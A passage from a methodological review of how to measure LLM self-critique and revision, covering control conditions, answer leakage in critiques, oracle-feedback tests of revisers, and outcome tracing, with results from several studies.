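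Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its old program makes small edits to it instead of trying another approach. When the model could see its previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect. Having the model write a diagnosis first made it copy less, but with the smallest model this used more than five times as many output tokens as fresh attempts.

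The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts improved. This held across six configurations from two model families, although two of the six were the same model at different numerical precisions. Revisers with much better first attempts might show no penalty. The scoring also favours fresh attempts, because a task counts as solved if any of the eight retries passes, which rewards variety. Variety would help less if the reviser had only one try. The model that wrote the faulty program also wrote the diagnoses, so the results don't show what a better outside critic could have done.

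A fresh attempt is a meaningful control only if the model can produce a different program. While preparing the experiment, Verma found that a model that always picks the most probable next word returns the same program every time, so the retries used random sampling in all conditions.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the parts of the feedback further, using three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 of these, but when the models saw only their failing code, they solved 8. Adding facts from running the tests raised the number to 26, while adding generic bullet points in the same layout raised it only to 11.

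The last comparison shows that the facts mattered, because the failing code and the layout were the same in both conditions. This differs from Verma's result, where test output had no detectable advantage over a content-free notice. Test output did not do better than starting again in either study. The tie in İşcan's experiment counts particularly against the feedback, because fresh attempts were at a disadvantage on tasks that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve. Fresh attempts may also have used less compute, as İşcan matched the amount of output but not the length of the prompts.

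An experimenter can measure what the critic contributes by comparing revisions made with a critique to revisions made with a bare notice or no critique. Comparing them to fresh attempts shows whether revising works better than starting over. When the 3-billion-parameter model revised with the test output, it scored 2.6 points higher than with the bare notice, though this difference could be chance, and 4.3 points lower than with fresh attempts.

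### Advice that fits any failure

Feedback can also beat fresh attempts without being specific to the failed answer. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts or stacks cubes. After a failure, the simulator reset the scene and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. A set of rules sorted each failure into one of 14 types and added fixed advice for that type to the prompt, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. All conditions started from the same 252 failures.

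| Feedback on each retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| None (fresh attempts) | 68.3% |
| Advice for the observed type of failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure at the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |

The advice beat fresh attempts by 17 points, and by about 15 points when Aphale and Singh gave both conditions the same total token budget. But advice meant for a different failure worked about as well. If fresh attempts had been the only control, the gain would have looked like strong evidence that feedback on failures helps. The difference between matched and mismatched advice was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 points in favour of mismatched advice to 4.8 points in favour of matched advice. The interval allows for a modest benefit from matching,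 but most of the gain seems to have come from tips that suit the task whatever went wrong.

If so, the model shouldn't need to fail before it gets the advice. On 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice in the prompt from the start. Success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, and success after all retries was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% for advice chosen after each failure. The prompt with early advice also had a differently worded instruction, so the advice may not account for the whole improvement. The study used coarse labels and ready-made text, and a critic that examined each program closely might have added more.

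The mismatched advice is a kind of shuffled critique. It helped a great deal here, whereas shuffled critiques hardly helped on WritingBench, probably because Kim and colleagues moved comments between unrelated writing tasks, where a request about one text seldom suits another. Aphale and Singh moved advice between failures at the same task, so their control kept everything that was useful for the task in general. Shuffling critiques within one kind of problem therefore measures what the critic adds by examining the particular answer, while shuffling across different kinds also counts the critic's knowledge of the task as part of its contribution.

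A control can also stay too close to the item in less obvious ways. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat a software command that has just failed. One control replaced the failed command in the model's record with a different failed command. This removed most but not all of the effect, because the substitute was a variant of the same correct command and shared most of its text with the command under test. A substitute from an unrelated task would have been a cleaner control.

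The wording of the prompt can also distort a control. An earlier prompt in the robot experiment told the model to use the "repair plan above" even in conditions that had no plan. Aphale and Singh replaced this with a neutral instruction and reran the main comparisons. Repeating rules that were already in the prompt still gave a lower recovery rate than fresh attempts. If the repeated rules had been the only control, the advice would have seemed to add 24 points instead of 17. Filler text can lower performance, so an experiment that uses it should also include a condition without it.

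Advice that suits one task can hurt performance on another. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, the ready-made advice was to grasp objects at the centre. The robot recovered from 82.5% of failures with this advice and 97.5% without it.

### Answer leakage

None of the five controls detects a critique that helps by giving away the solution. Shuffling the critiques removes the benefit of a leaked answer just as it removes the benefit of a good diagnosis, because both apply to only one item. The critic then gets credit for a large net gain, although it may only have solved the problem itself and passed on the answer.

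In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they tested a 7-billion-parameter critic they had trained to examine mathematical solutions step by step. Two models of different sizes solved math problems and then revised the solutions the critic judged wrong. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Critic | 7-billion-parameter reviser | 72-billion-parameter reviser |
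|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepCritic-7B | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.0% | 83.4% |

The prompt told the critics to stop at the first wrong step, but the DeepSeek model often continued to the end of the solution and produced the correct answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues flagged its results as biased and listed them separately because those results depended heavily on the model's own skill at solving problems. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have looked like the best critic.

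The other critics may also have leaked answers, though less completely. In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution contains a false claim about divisibility. DeepCritic refutes the claim and, in the process, derives that the smallest of the four integers must be *k*² − 3 for some whole number *k*. The reviser then only has to find the first *k* that makes this positive and even, which is 3. This gives 6, 8, 10 and 12, which sum to 36. DeepCritic's comment contains most of this derivation, though not the final answer.

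Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models could potentially supervise stronger ones, because their 7-billion-parameter critic corrected a 72-billion-parameter model. This would be more convincing if the critic had found faults in problems it couldn't solve. If it mostly solved the problems itself in its comments, the result shows that a small model trained to reason at length can sometimes supply answers that a larger one missed. The comparison also has no condition without a critique, so DeepCritic's gains of 3.2 and 5.0 points are raw revision gains.

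The simplest way to detect leakage is to search each critique for the correct answer. The text under review may already contain that answer, for instance as an intermediate result, so a match should count as a leak only if the answer is missing from that text. A search misses answers written in another form, such as 0.5 for ½, and would miss the formula in the DeepCritic example. It also produces false positives when the answer is a common number like 2.

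The search should also cover wrong answers. If the experimenter flags only critiques that contain the correct answer, a critic that confidently supplies wrong ones will seem not to leak answers. A broader test is to give a separate model the critique without the question or the initial answer, and ask it to state the final answer if it can. If it often succeeds, the critiques contain enough information to make the reviser's task trivial.

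Once experimenters can find leaked answers, they can mask them. In *Feedback Friction*, the model that wrote the feedback had the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution, so the risk of leakage was high. Its prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer, and a later step masked any answer that still appeared. On multiple-choice questions, this step covered all the ways of writing the correct letter. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) also scans feedback for text that reveals the answer, then masks it. But masking can leave clues. If a comment names options A, B and D and has a blank in place of another letter, the reviser can work out that the blank is C.

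Masking also makes the experiment less realistic. A colleague who notices that a total should be 36 would normally just say so, and this would be good criticism. For some errors, the correction is the answer. In one of the simple test tasks that Saunders and colleagues used, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a proper critique names a question that the model got wrong and gives the right option. If the option is masked, the critique only reports that the model's answer is wrong. Masking penalises a critic for being specific on tasks like this, so the experimenter would do better to choose problems with longer solutions, where a critic can locate a mistake without completing the work.

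Another option is to leave the critiques unchanged and score those that leak the answer separately. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this for a whole critic, but an experimenter can also do it item by item. The items without leaks are not a fair sample, because a critic tends to reveal the answer on problems it can solve. Removing those problems leaves that critic with harder ones, while a critic that never reveals answers keeps its easy ones. To compare two critics, the experimenter should use only the items on which neither leaked, and report how many remain.

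Another control gives the reviser only the critic's final answer, to measure how much the leak alone helps. If the reviser does as well as with the full critique, the explanation contributed nothing to the score. A revision can also have a correct final answer but poor reasoning. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a small model rewrite its wrong solutions using feedback, then training it on the rewrites. The feedback normally contained both a critique and the correct answer. Removing the answer lowered the model's later accuracy on math benchmarks by 0.85 points, and removing the critique lowered it by 5.90. With only the answer, the model probably reached it without correcting the reasoning, and so learned to state answers instead of deriving them. Where leakage is likely, the experimenter should score the revised reasoning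 as well as the final answer.

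## Measuring the reviser alone with feedback known to be correct

Controls show how much a critique added to a revision, but not whether a small gain is due to the critic or the reviser. To test the reviser alone, experimenters make the feedback correct and complete, then vary the reviser. This sets *d* to 1 in the fix-rate formula, so the fix rate equals *e*, the reviser's success rate with correct critiques.

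When the feedback is known to be correct, any remaining failure comes from the reviser or from feedback that is hard to use. If an essay is 12 words too long, "cut 12 words" is correct and complete, but the reviser still has to choose which words to cut and keep count.

### Removing named words

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wanted a model to rewrite summaries using people's comments, so they first checked which models could follow a comment. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told each model to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct revisions. The model sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI had not published them.

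| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The feedback identified the problem for the models, yet even the largest ones failed more than 60% of the time. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did no better than the original GPT-3 at the two larger sizes. In an experiment comparing critics on a task like this, with one of the smaller models as the reviser, a perfect critic would have looked almost useless.

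### Exact feedback on writing constraints

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* is a much larger test with recent models. Researchers at Shenzhen University gave 19 models writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- Exact-length tasks set a word count, between 10 and 500, and list a few words or phrases that the text must contain.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to occupy certain positions or to end certain sentences.
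- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences, and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

Each model wrote a first draft. If the draft broke any constraint, the program listed every violation and the model revised, with the earlier drafts and lists still in the conversation. The process stopped when a draft met all the constraints or the model had made eight revisions. The program used the same rules to write the feedback and to judge success, so the feedback couldn't be wrong or leave anything out.

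Averaged over the three kinds of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include drafts that were right the first time. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 16.3% before any revision, so eight rounds of exact feedback raised its success by only about one percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol started at 57.9%. The exact-length tasks show revision skill more clearly, because no model got more than 7.3% of its first drafts right. Final success there ranged from 1.5% to 99.6%.

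Revision skill did not follow model size overall. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, well ahead of Qwen3 32B (56.0%) and slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 70B (72.6%). Among the five standard Qwen3 models, however, success rose with each increase in size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Size may therefore be a reasonable guide to revision skill among models with similar training, but the differences between model families were large enough to outweigh it.

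The ranking also changed with the task. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45.1 points on exact-length tasks and lost to it by 22.5 points on lexical ones. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 79.0% of exact-length tasks with its own chat prompt format, but on only 47.7% with a plain-text one. An estimate of *e* therefore applies only to a reviser on a particular kind of task with a particular prompt.

### Identical drafts, different revisers

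In the main test, each model revised its own drafts, so some models might have done better because they started from better drafts. To check this, the researchers gave different revisers identical drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other models, having both models revise Llama's drafts and the other model's.

| Draft written by | Other reviser | Success with Llama 3.1 8B revising | Success with the other model revising | Llama's lead |
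|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 42.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% | 55.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 59.2 points |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% | 68.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 63.3 points |
| GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% | 77.1 points |

When revising identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B led by 42.5 to 77.1 points, far more than chance could explain. Changing the draft while keeping the same reviser made a difference of at most about 9 points, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. Better first drafts therefore don't explain Llama's success.

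The researchers chose exact-length tasks for this comparison because the smaller models differed most clearly there, so the gaps would probably be narrower on other tasks. In a separate check on 60 tasks, Llama stayed ahead of Gemma, and Gemma ahead of Qwen3 14B, under three wordings of the feedback and with random decoding. Each reviser kept its own chat format, which helps Llama a great deal. The researchers didn't run all of these revisers in one common format, so some of Llama's lead may come from its format.

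### Requested and actual changes in length

Success rates don't show how a revision missed its target. In another experiment, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* kept each text fixed and changed only the target length, so that the feedback was to add or cut 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Ten models each made one revision per request. The researchers plotted the median change in word count against the requested change. For a perfect reviser, the two would always be equal.

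The models departed from this ideal in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47.4% of the time and left the word count unchanged in 49.8% of its revisions. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. With that model as the reviser, a critic's correct report that a text was ten words too long would usually not have changed its length.

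Post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of edits in the right direction from 30.7% to 90.1%, but raised Qwen3 8B's only from 39.1% to 47.4%. This difference may help explain why a small Llama model could beat a larger Qwen model.

Gemma 2 9B's median edits were close to the requested changes in both directions, but it succeeded on only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, probably because its individual edits overshot or undershot the target.

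The curves were similar on two separate sets of texts, so they seem to describe lasting habits. They are less useful for predicting ordinary revisions, where the conversation also contains earlier drafts. Using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average prediction error from 17.45 words to 15.54, but for six of the nine models compared, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

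### Feedback written with the answer key

A program usually can't explain what is wrong with a solution to a science problem, so *Feedback Friction* used GPT-4.1 mini with the answer key. The revisers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They answered nine sets of questions on math, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read all the previous attempts and feedback and explained what had gone wrong or how to reach the answer, without revealing it. The reviser then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Revisers retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

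The researchers compared each reviser with a target accuracy, which they define as the accuracy of an ideal model that incorporates all the feedback. The target can be below 100% because even a model with the answer key can write bad feedback. For one task, multiplying numbers in base 16, the researchers set a lower target because the feedback was imperfect. The size of any shortfall therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much of the feedback was usable.

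All five revisers levelled off below their targets. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. After ten rounds, even the best revisers were 15% to 25% below target on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and 3% to 8% below on GPQA. Both versions of Claude, however, reached nearly perfect accuracy in ordinary five-digit multiplication.

With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy was 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Its GPQA accuracy without the detailed feedback, about 86%, is surprisingly low, because the questions have four options and a reviser that crossed off each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. The researchers found that on multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with one or two options across many rounds.

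To find out why some answers were still wrong at the end, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini read the attempts and feedback for Claude's unsolved questions and categorize each failure. They call a failure "feedback resistance" when the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't incorporate it.

| Questions | Reviser | Feedback resistance | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
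| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Both | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

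Human annotators checked a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. But the AIME percentages are based on only a handful of problems, since the whole set has 30. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, faulty feedback accounted for at least a quarter of the remaining errors. In one legal question about fire insurance, GPT-4.1 mini had the answer but repeatedly steered the reviser away from the correct theory. An experimenter who wants to estimate *e* should check the feedback and exclude the faulty cases, because *d* is not 1 when the feedback is wrong.

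"Resistance" is also a broad label, because a failure to use feedback can be hard to separate from a lack of knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answers wheat. The feedback implies that wheat is wrong and suggests reviewing the historical timeline to find the crop that came first. Scout answers wheat again. It ignored the hint that wheat was wrong, but the feedback couldn't name the right crop without giving away the answer, and Scout may not have known the history well enough to find it.

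The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions, which is some evidence that the questions themselves were not the main obstacle. Of the 163 MMLU Pro questions that at least one model still had wrong at the end, 30 were wrong for all three. On GPQA, it was 2 of 29. But each model revised its own answers and received feedback written for those answers, so the study can't isolate differences in revision skill as cleanly as the comparison with identical drafts can.

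### Feedback from the grading checklist

Many critiques concern essays, legal arguments and other work without a single correct answer. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests revisers on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and math. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average. GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the response passes only if it meets them all. In the guided setting, the feedback identifies the criteria that the response failed, and the model revises it. Each model gives an initial answer and then makes up to four revisions. In a separate setting, the model revises without feedback.

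| Model | Initial answer | After one guided revision | After four guided revisions | After four turns without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 30.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 45.0% | 64.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% | 54.6% | 88.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 98.4% | 20.8% |

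Among the ordinary open-weight models in this table, guided scores after five turns ranged from 30.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 88.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. Across all models in the main results, they ranged from 22.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 98.4% for Claude Opus 4.1. Larger Llama 3.1 models did better only up to a point. The 70B version scored far higher than the 8B, but the 405B finished slightly below the 70B. Models with better first answers did not always finish higher. GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 but finished almost 20 points behind it.

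In Lee and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 is the only open-weight model with at least 70 billion parameters to score above 90%, at 91.4%. For most large open-weight models, the figures therefore don't support their conclusion that such models can use the feedback to reach near-perfect results within five turns.

Scores barely changed without feedback, so the chance to revise accounts for almost none of the gains made with it. But checklist feedback also reveals the grading criteria. In another experiment, the model was given the whole checklist without being told which criteria it had failed. After one revision, Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.0% with the whole checklist, slightly above its 43.2% with feedback on the failed criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.7% with the whole checklist and 76.4% with feedback on the failed criteria. Most of the improvement in the first revision therefore came from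 seeing the checklist. Feedback on the failed criteria mattered more in later revisions. By the fifth turn, Llama 3.1 70B had reached 69.7% with that feedback, but only 48.2% with the whole checklist.

A critic that hasn't seen the checklist can't pass on this information. Results from the guided setting therefore show what a reviser can do when it receives the exact grading standard. The same reviser will probably fix fewer answers with ordinary critiques, even good ones. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half the checklist, the models incorporated those points but still struggled with the others. If a critic finds half the flaws, even a skilled reviser may fail a test that requires fixing all of them.

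### Turning a test into an estimate of *e*

To estimate *e*, the experimenter counts how many initially flawed answers the reviser fixes in one revision. Published results often give the success rate for all answers, including those that were right at the start. If correct answers stay correct, the conversion is

*e* = (success after one revision − initial success) / (1 − initial success)

On the exact-length tasks, for example, 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts succeeded, and 32.4% of the tasks were complete after one revision. The estimate of *e* is therefore (32.4 − 5.2) / (100 − 5.2), or 28.7%. The table applies the same calculation to other results from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. Revision can't spoil a correct draft here, because the process stops at the first success.

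| Reviser | Initial success | Success after one revision | Success after eight | *e* for one revision | Flawed drafts fixed within eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 37.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 28.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 11.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 9.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 13.6% |

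How strong a reviser looks depends on how many revisions it is allowed. Llama 3.1 8B looks strong after eight attempts, but it fixed only 9.3% of its flawed drafts in one, so it would be a weak reviser for this task in an experiment that allows a single revision. The two strongest models also look about equal after eight revisions, when both had fixed nearly everything, but Claude Opus 5 fixed about 9 percentage points more than the other in one revision.

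We can't calculate the result for one revision from the result for eight, or the reverse. If Llama 3.1 8B had kept fixing 9.3% of the remaining drafts in each round, it would have fixed about 54% within eight rounds, but it fixed 78.7%. The same calculation for Qwen3 14B gives about 21%, but it fixed 13.6%. Llama became more successful in later rounds, while Qwen often got stuck. Extra rounds seldom help a reviser that is stuck. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B, though 19 of the 144 ran out of context before then. The test should therefore allow the same number of revisions as the experiment on critics.

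The experimenter also needs the unaided fix rate, *u*, for the same flawed answers. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* has no condition without feedback, so it gives estimates of *e* but not of (*e* − *u*). RefineBench allows a rough estimate of the difference because it tests revision both with and without feedback. If guided revision broke no passing answers, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 40.4% of its flawed answers in one guided revision. Without feedback, its overall score rose by only 0.1 points. That rise is a net change, so new mistakes may have cancelled out some repairs, but (*e* − *u*) is probably not far below 40 points.

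With both quantities, the experimenter can estimate how often a critic identifies the flaw. The formula for the net critique gain, *d*(*e* − *u*), rearranges to

*d* = net critique gain / (*e* − *u*)

Suppose a reviser has an *e* of 60% and a *u* of 10%, and a critic's comments produce a net gain of 20 points. Then *d* is 20 / 50, or 0.4. With a reviser whose *e* is only 15% and whose *u* is still 10%, the same critic would produce a net gain of 2 points. The estimate of *d* would still be 0.4, but a one-point error in the gain would move it to 0.2 or 0.6.

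This estimate assumes that the critic's correct comments are as easy to use as the oracle feedback, but they may be vaguer or less complete. If the reviser could fix only 40% of the answers after the critic's correct comments, the true *d* in the first example would be 20 / 30, or about 0.67, so the estimate would have been too low. Misleading comments also lower the estimate, while answer leakage can raise it. To limit these problems, the experimenter should write the oracle feedback in the form the critics use, with similar length and detail, and test it on the same frozen answers.

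### From exact constraints to open-ended critiques

Checkable constraints are convenient for testing revisers, but most critics comment on arguments, solutions or style. A reviser that cuts exactly 12 words on request may not be able to repair an argument. Scheurer and colleagues assumed these skills were linked when they used the word-removal test to choose a reviser for summaries. The choice worked reasonably well. When they generated 20 revisions with the largest InstructGPT model and kept the one most similar to the feedback, that revision incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions made without feedback. But they didn't try the smaller models on summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the test had ranked the revisers correctly.

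Four models appear in both *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* and RefineBench, which allows a rough comparison. The constraint figures are averages over the three kinds of task.

| Model | Final success on constraints | Final success on RefineBench | Flawed drafts fixed in one revision, constraints | Flawed answers fixed in one revision, RefineBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 30.1% | 26.5% | 14.7% |
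| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 69.7% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% | 76.0% | 28.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 40.0% | 64.4% | 10.0% | 30.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest final success on the constraints and the lowest on RefineBench. The Qwen models are hard to compare across the two studies because they used extended reasoning on RefineBench but not on the constraints. Of the two Llama models, which don't have this problem, the smaller was slightly better at meeting constraints, but the larger was far better at revising open-ended work. This is probably because RefineBench also requires knowledge. A model may correctly interpret feedback that its legal essay has to discuss a certain defence but lack the legal knowledge to do so.

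Two tests can rank models differently even when both use feedback based on answer keys or rubrics. Llama 4 Maverick was the strongest of the three Llama models overall in *Feedback Friction*, but in RefineBench's guided setting it scored 59.2%, below the smaller Llama 4 Scout's 64.3%.

A handful of models can't show how closely the skills are related in general, and a larger sample might reveal a moderate correlation. But the reversal between the two Llama models is large enough that choosing a reviser by a constraint test alone is risky. An experimenter comparing critics of legal essays should measure *e* on legal essays, using correct comments like those a good critic would write.

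## Tracing why a correct critique does not produce a fix

The success rate *e* measures how often, on average, a reviser succeeds with correct feedback, but not why it fails. The reviser may have ignored the feedback, misapplied it, or broken something else while following it. When the critic is sometimes wrong, a failed revision may not be the reviser's fault. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by tracing each critique to its outcome.

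### Classifying the outcomes

The procedure is to determine, for each item, whether the critique was correct, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether the revision fixed the flaw, replaced it with another, or damaged a part that was sound.

| Initial answer | Critique | What the reviser did | Outcome | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Correct | Acted on it and fixed the flaw | Repair | Neither |
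| Flawed | Correct | Acted on it but reached another wrong answer | Miscorrection | Reviser |
| Flawed | Correct | Acted on it but broke a sound part | Damage | Reviser |
| Flawed | Correct | Did not act on it | Ignored critique | Reviser |
| Flawed | Misleading | Followed it, leaving the answer wrong | Misled revision | Critic, partly reviser |
| Flawed | Missed the flaw | Left the flaw in place | Missed flaw | Critic |
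| Correct | False objection | Followed it and ruined the answer | Damage | Critic, partly reviser |
| Correct | False objection | Kept the answer | Harmless false objection | Critic |

In the last row, the critic objected to a sound answer but the final answer is still correct, so a score based on the revision won't reveal the critic's mistake. When the reviser does repair a flaw, it might have found that flaw without the critique, so the no-critique control is still necessary. If a critique makes several points, the experimenter should trace each one separately.

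Some correct critiques fit none of these rows because the reviser cannot act on them. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models wrote research papers and revised them after reviews. Across 22 papers, 133 of the reviewers' complaints came up again after revision. Of these, 56 could not be resolved by editing the text because they required things such as a new model or a comparison with another method. An experimenter should count such critiques separately and not treat them as failures of either model.

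The classification also separates the two steps that *e* combines:

*e* = share of correct critiques acted on × share of those that led to a fix

This assumes that a reviser never fixes a flaw after ignoring the critique. Suppose two revisers both have an *e* of 30%. One acts on every correct critique and succeeds 30% of the time, while the other acts on only 30% of them and always succeeds. The first lacks the skill to make most of the repairs, but the second has it and might only need a different prompt to be useful.

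### One reviser and three critics

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced critiques in much this way on 100 olympiad math problems with numeric answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Three critics then judged these solutions without seeing the answer key. One was Gemini itself, as a self-review condition. The others were gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each critic accepted or rejected each solution and explained why. After a rejection, Gemini revised its solution once.

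| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Of these, repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Of these, changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Of these, returned unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Of these, ruined | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, returned unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

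Self-review caught 85% of the errors and raised accuracy by 6 points, while gpt-oss-20b caught only 56% but raised accuracy by 12. Only the gain with gpt-oss-20b was too large to attribute to chance. Llama accepted nearly every solution, including one whose answer was 6 when the correct answer was 133, and changed no final answers.

A reviser can hide a critic's errors by not acting on them. Gemini kept its answer after 15 of self-review's 18 false rejections and changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the other three. In one case, self-review objected that 17 sets of points would not give 17 distinct circles, and Gemini changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. Counting only the ruined answers would put the damage at 3 of 52 and make self-review look fairly safe. If all 18 false rejections had led to wrong answers, Gemini's final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% with no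 critic.

Tanveer also reports that 15% of self-review's rejections led to a repair (9 of 59), compared with 43% of gpt-oss-20b's (12 of 28). This comparison exaggerates the difference in how useful the critiques were, because 18 of the answers self-review rejected were already correct and could not be repaired. Among wrong answers only, the rates are 22% and 44%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Critiques from gpt-oss-20b led to only three more repairs, which account for half of its 6-point lead in accuracy. The other half came from the three correct answers that self-review made wrong, and the whole lead could also be due to chance.

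### Rejecting the right answers and repairing them

The study's title says that a critic's capability governs which answers it rejects, not how well the reviser repairs them. The evidence strongly supports the first part for these two critics. Self-review wrongly rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b never rejected a correct answer that self-review accepted.

The second part is much less certain. When Gemini changed its answer, it reached the correct one in 9 of 35 cases after self-review and 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, and Tanveer acknowledges that the comparison is too small to show that repair skill was the same. Tanveer also describes the rates of miscorrection after an attempted change as almost identical, at 39% and 43%, but those figures are shares of all rejections, including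 the ones Gemini ignored. Among the wrong answers that Gemini changed, 23 of 32 (72%) were miscorrected after self-review and 12 of 24 (50%) after review by gpt-oss-20b.

We can apply the formula for *e* if we treat every rejection of a wrong answer as a correct critique. With self-review, Gemini acted on 78% of these rejections and fixed 28% of the answers it changed, which gives 22% overall. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, it acted on 89% and fixed 50%, which gives 44%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how often Gemini's changes fixed the answer. The counts are small, but repair does not appear to have been equally good with both critics.

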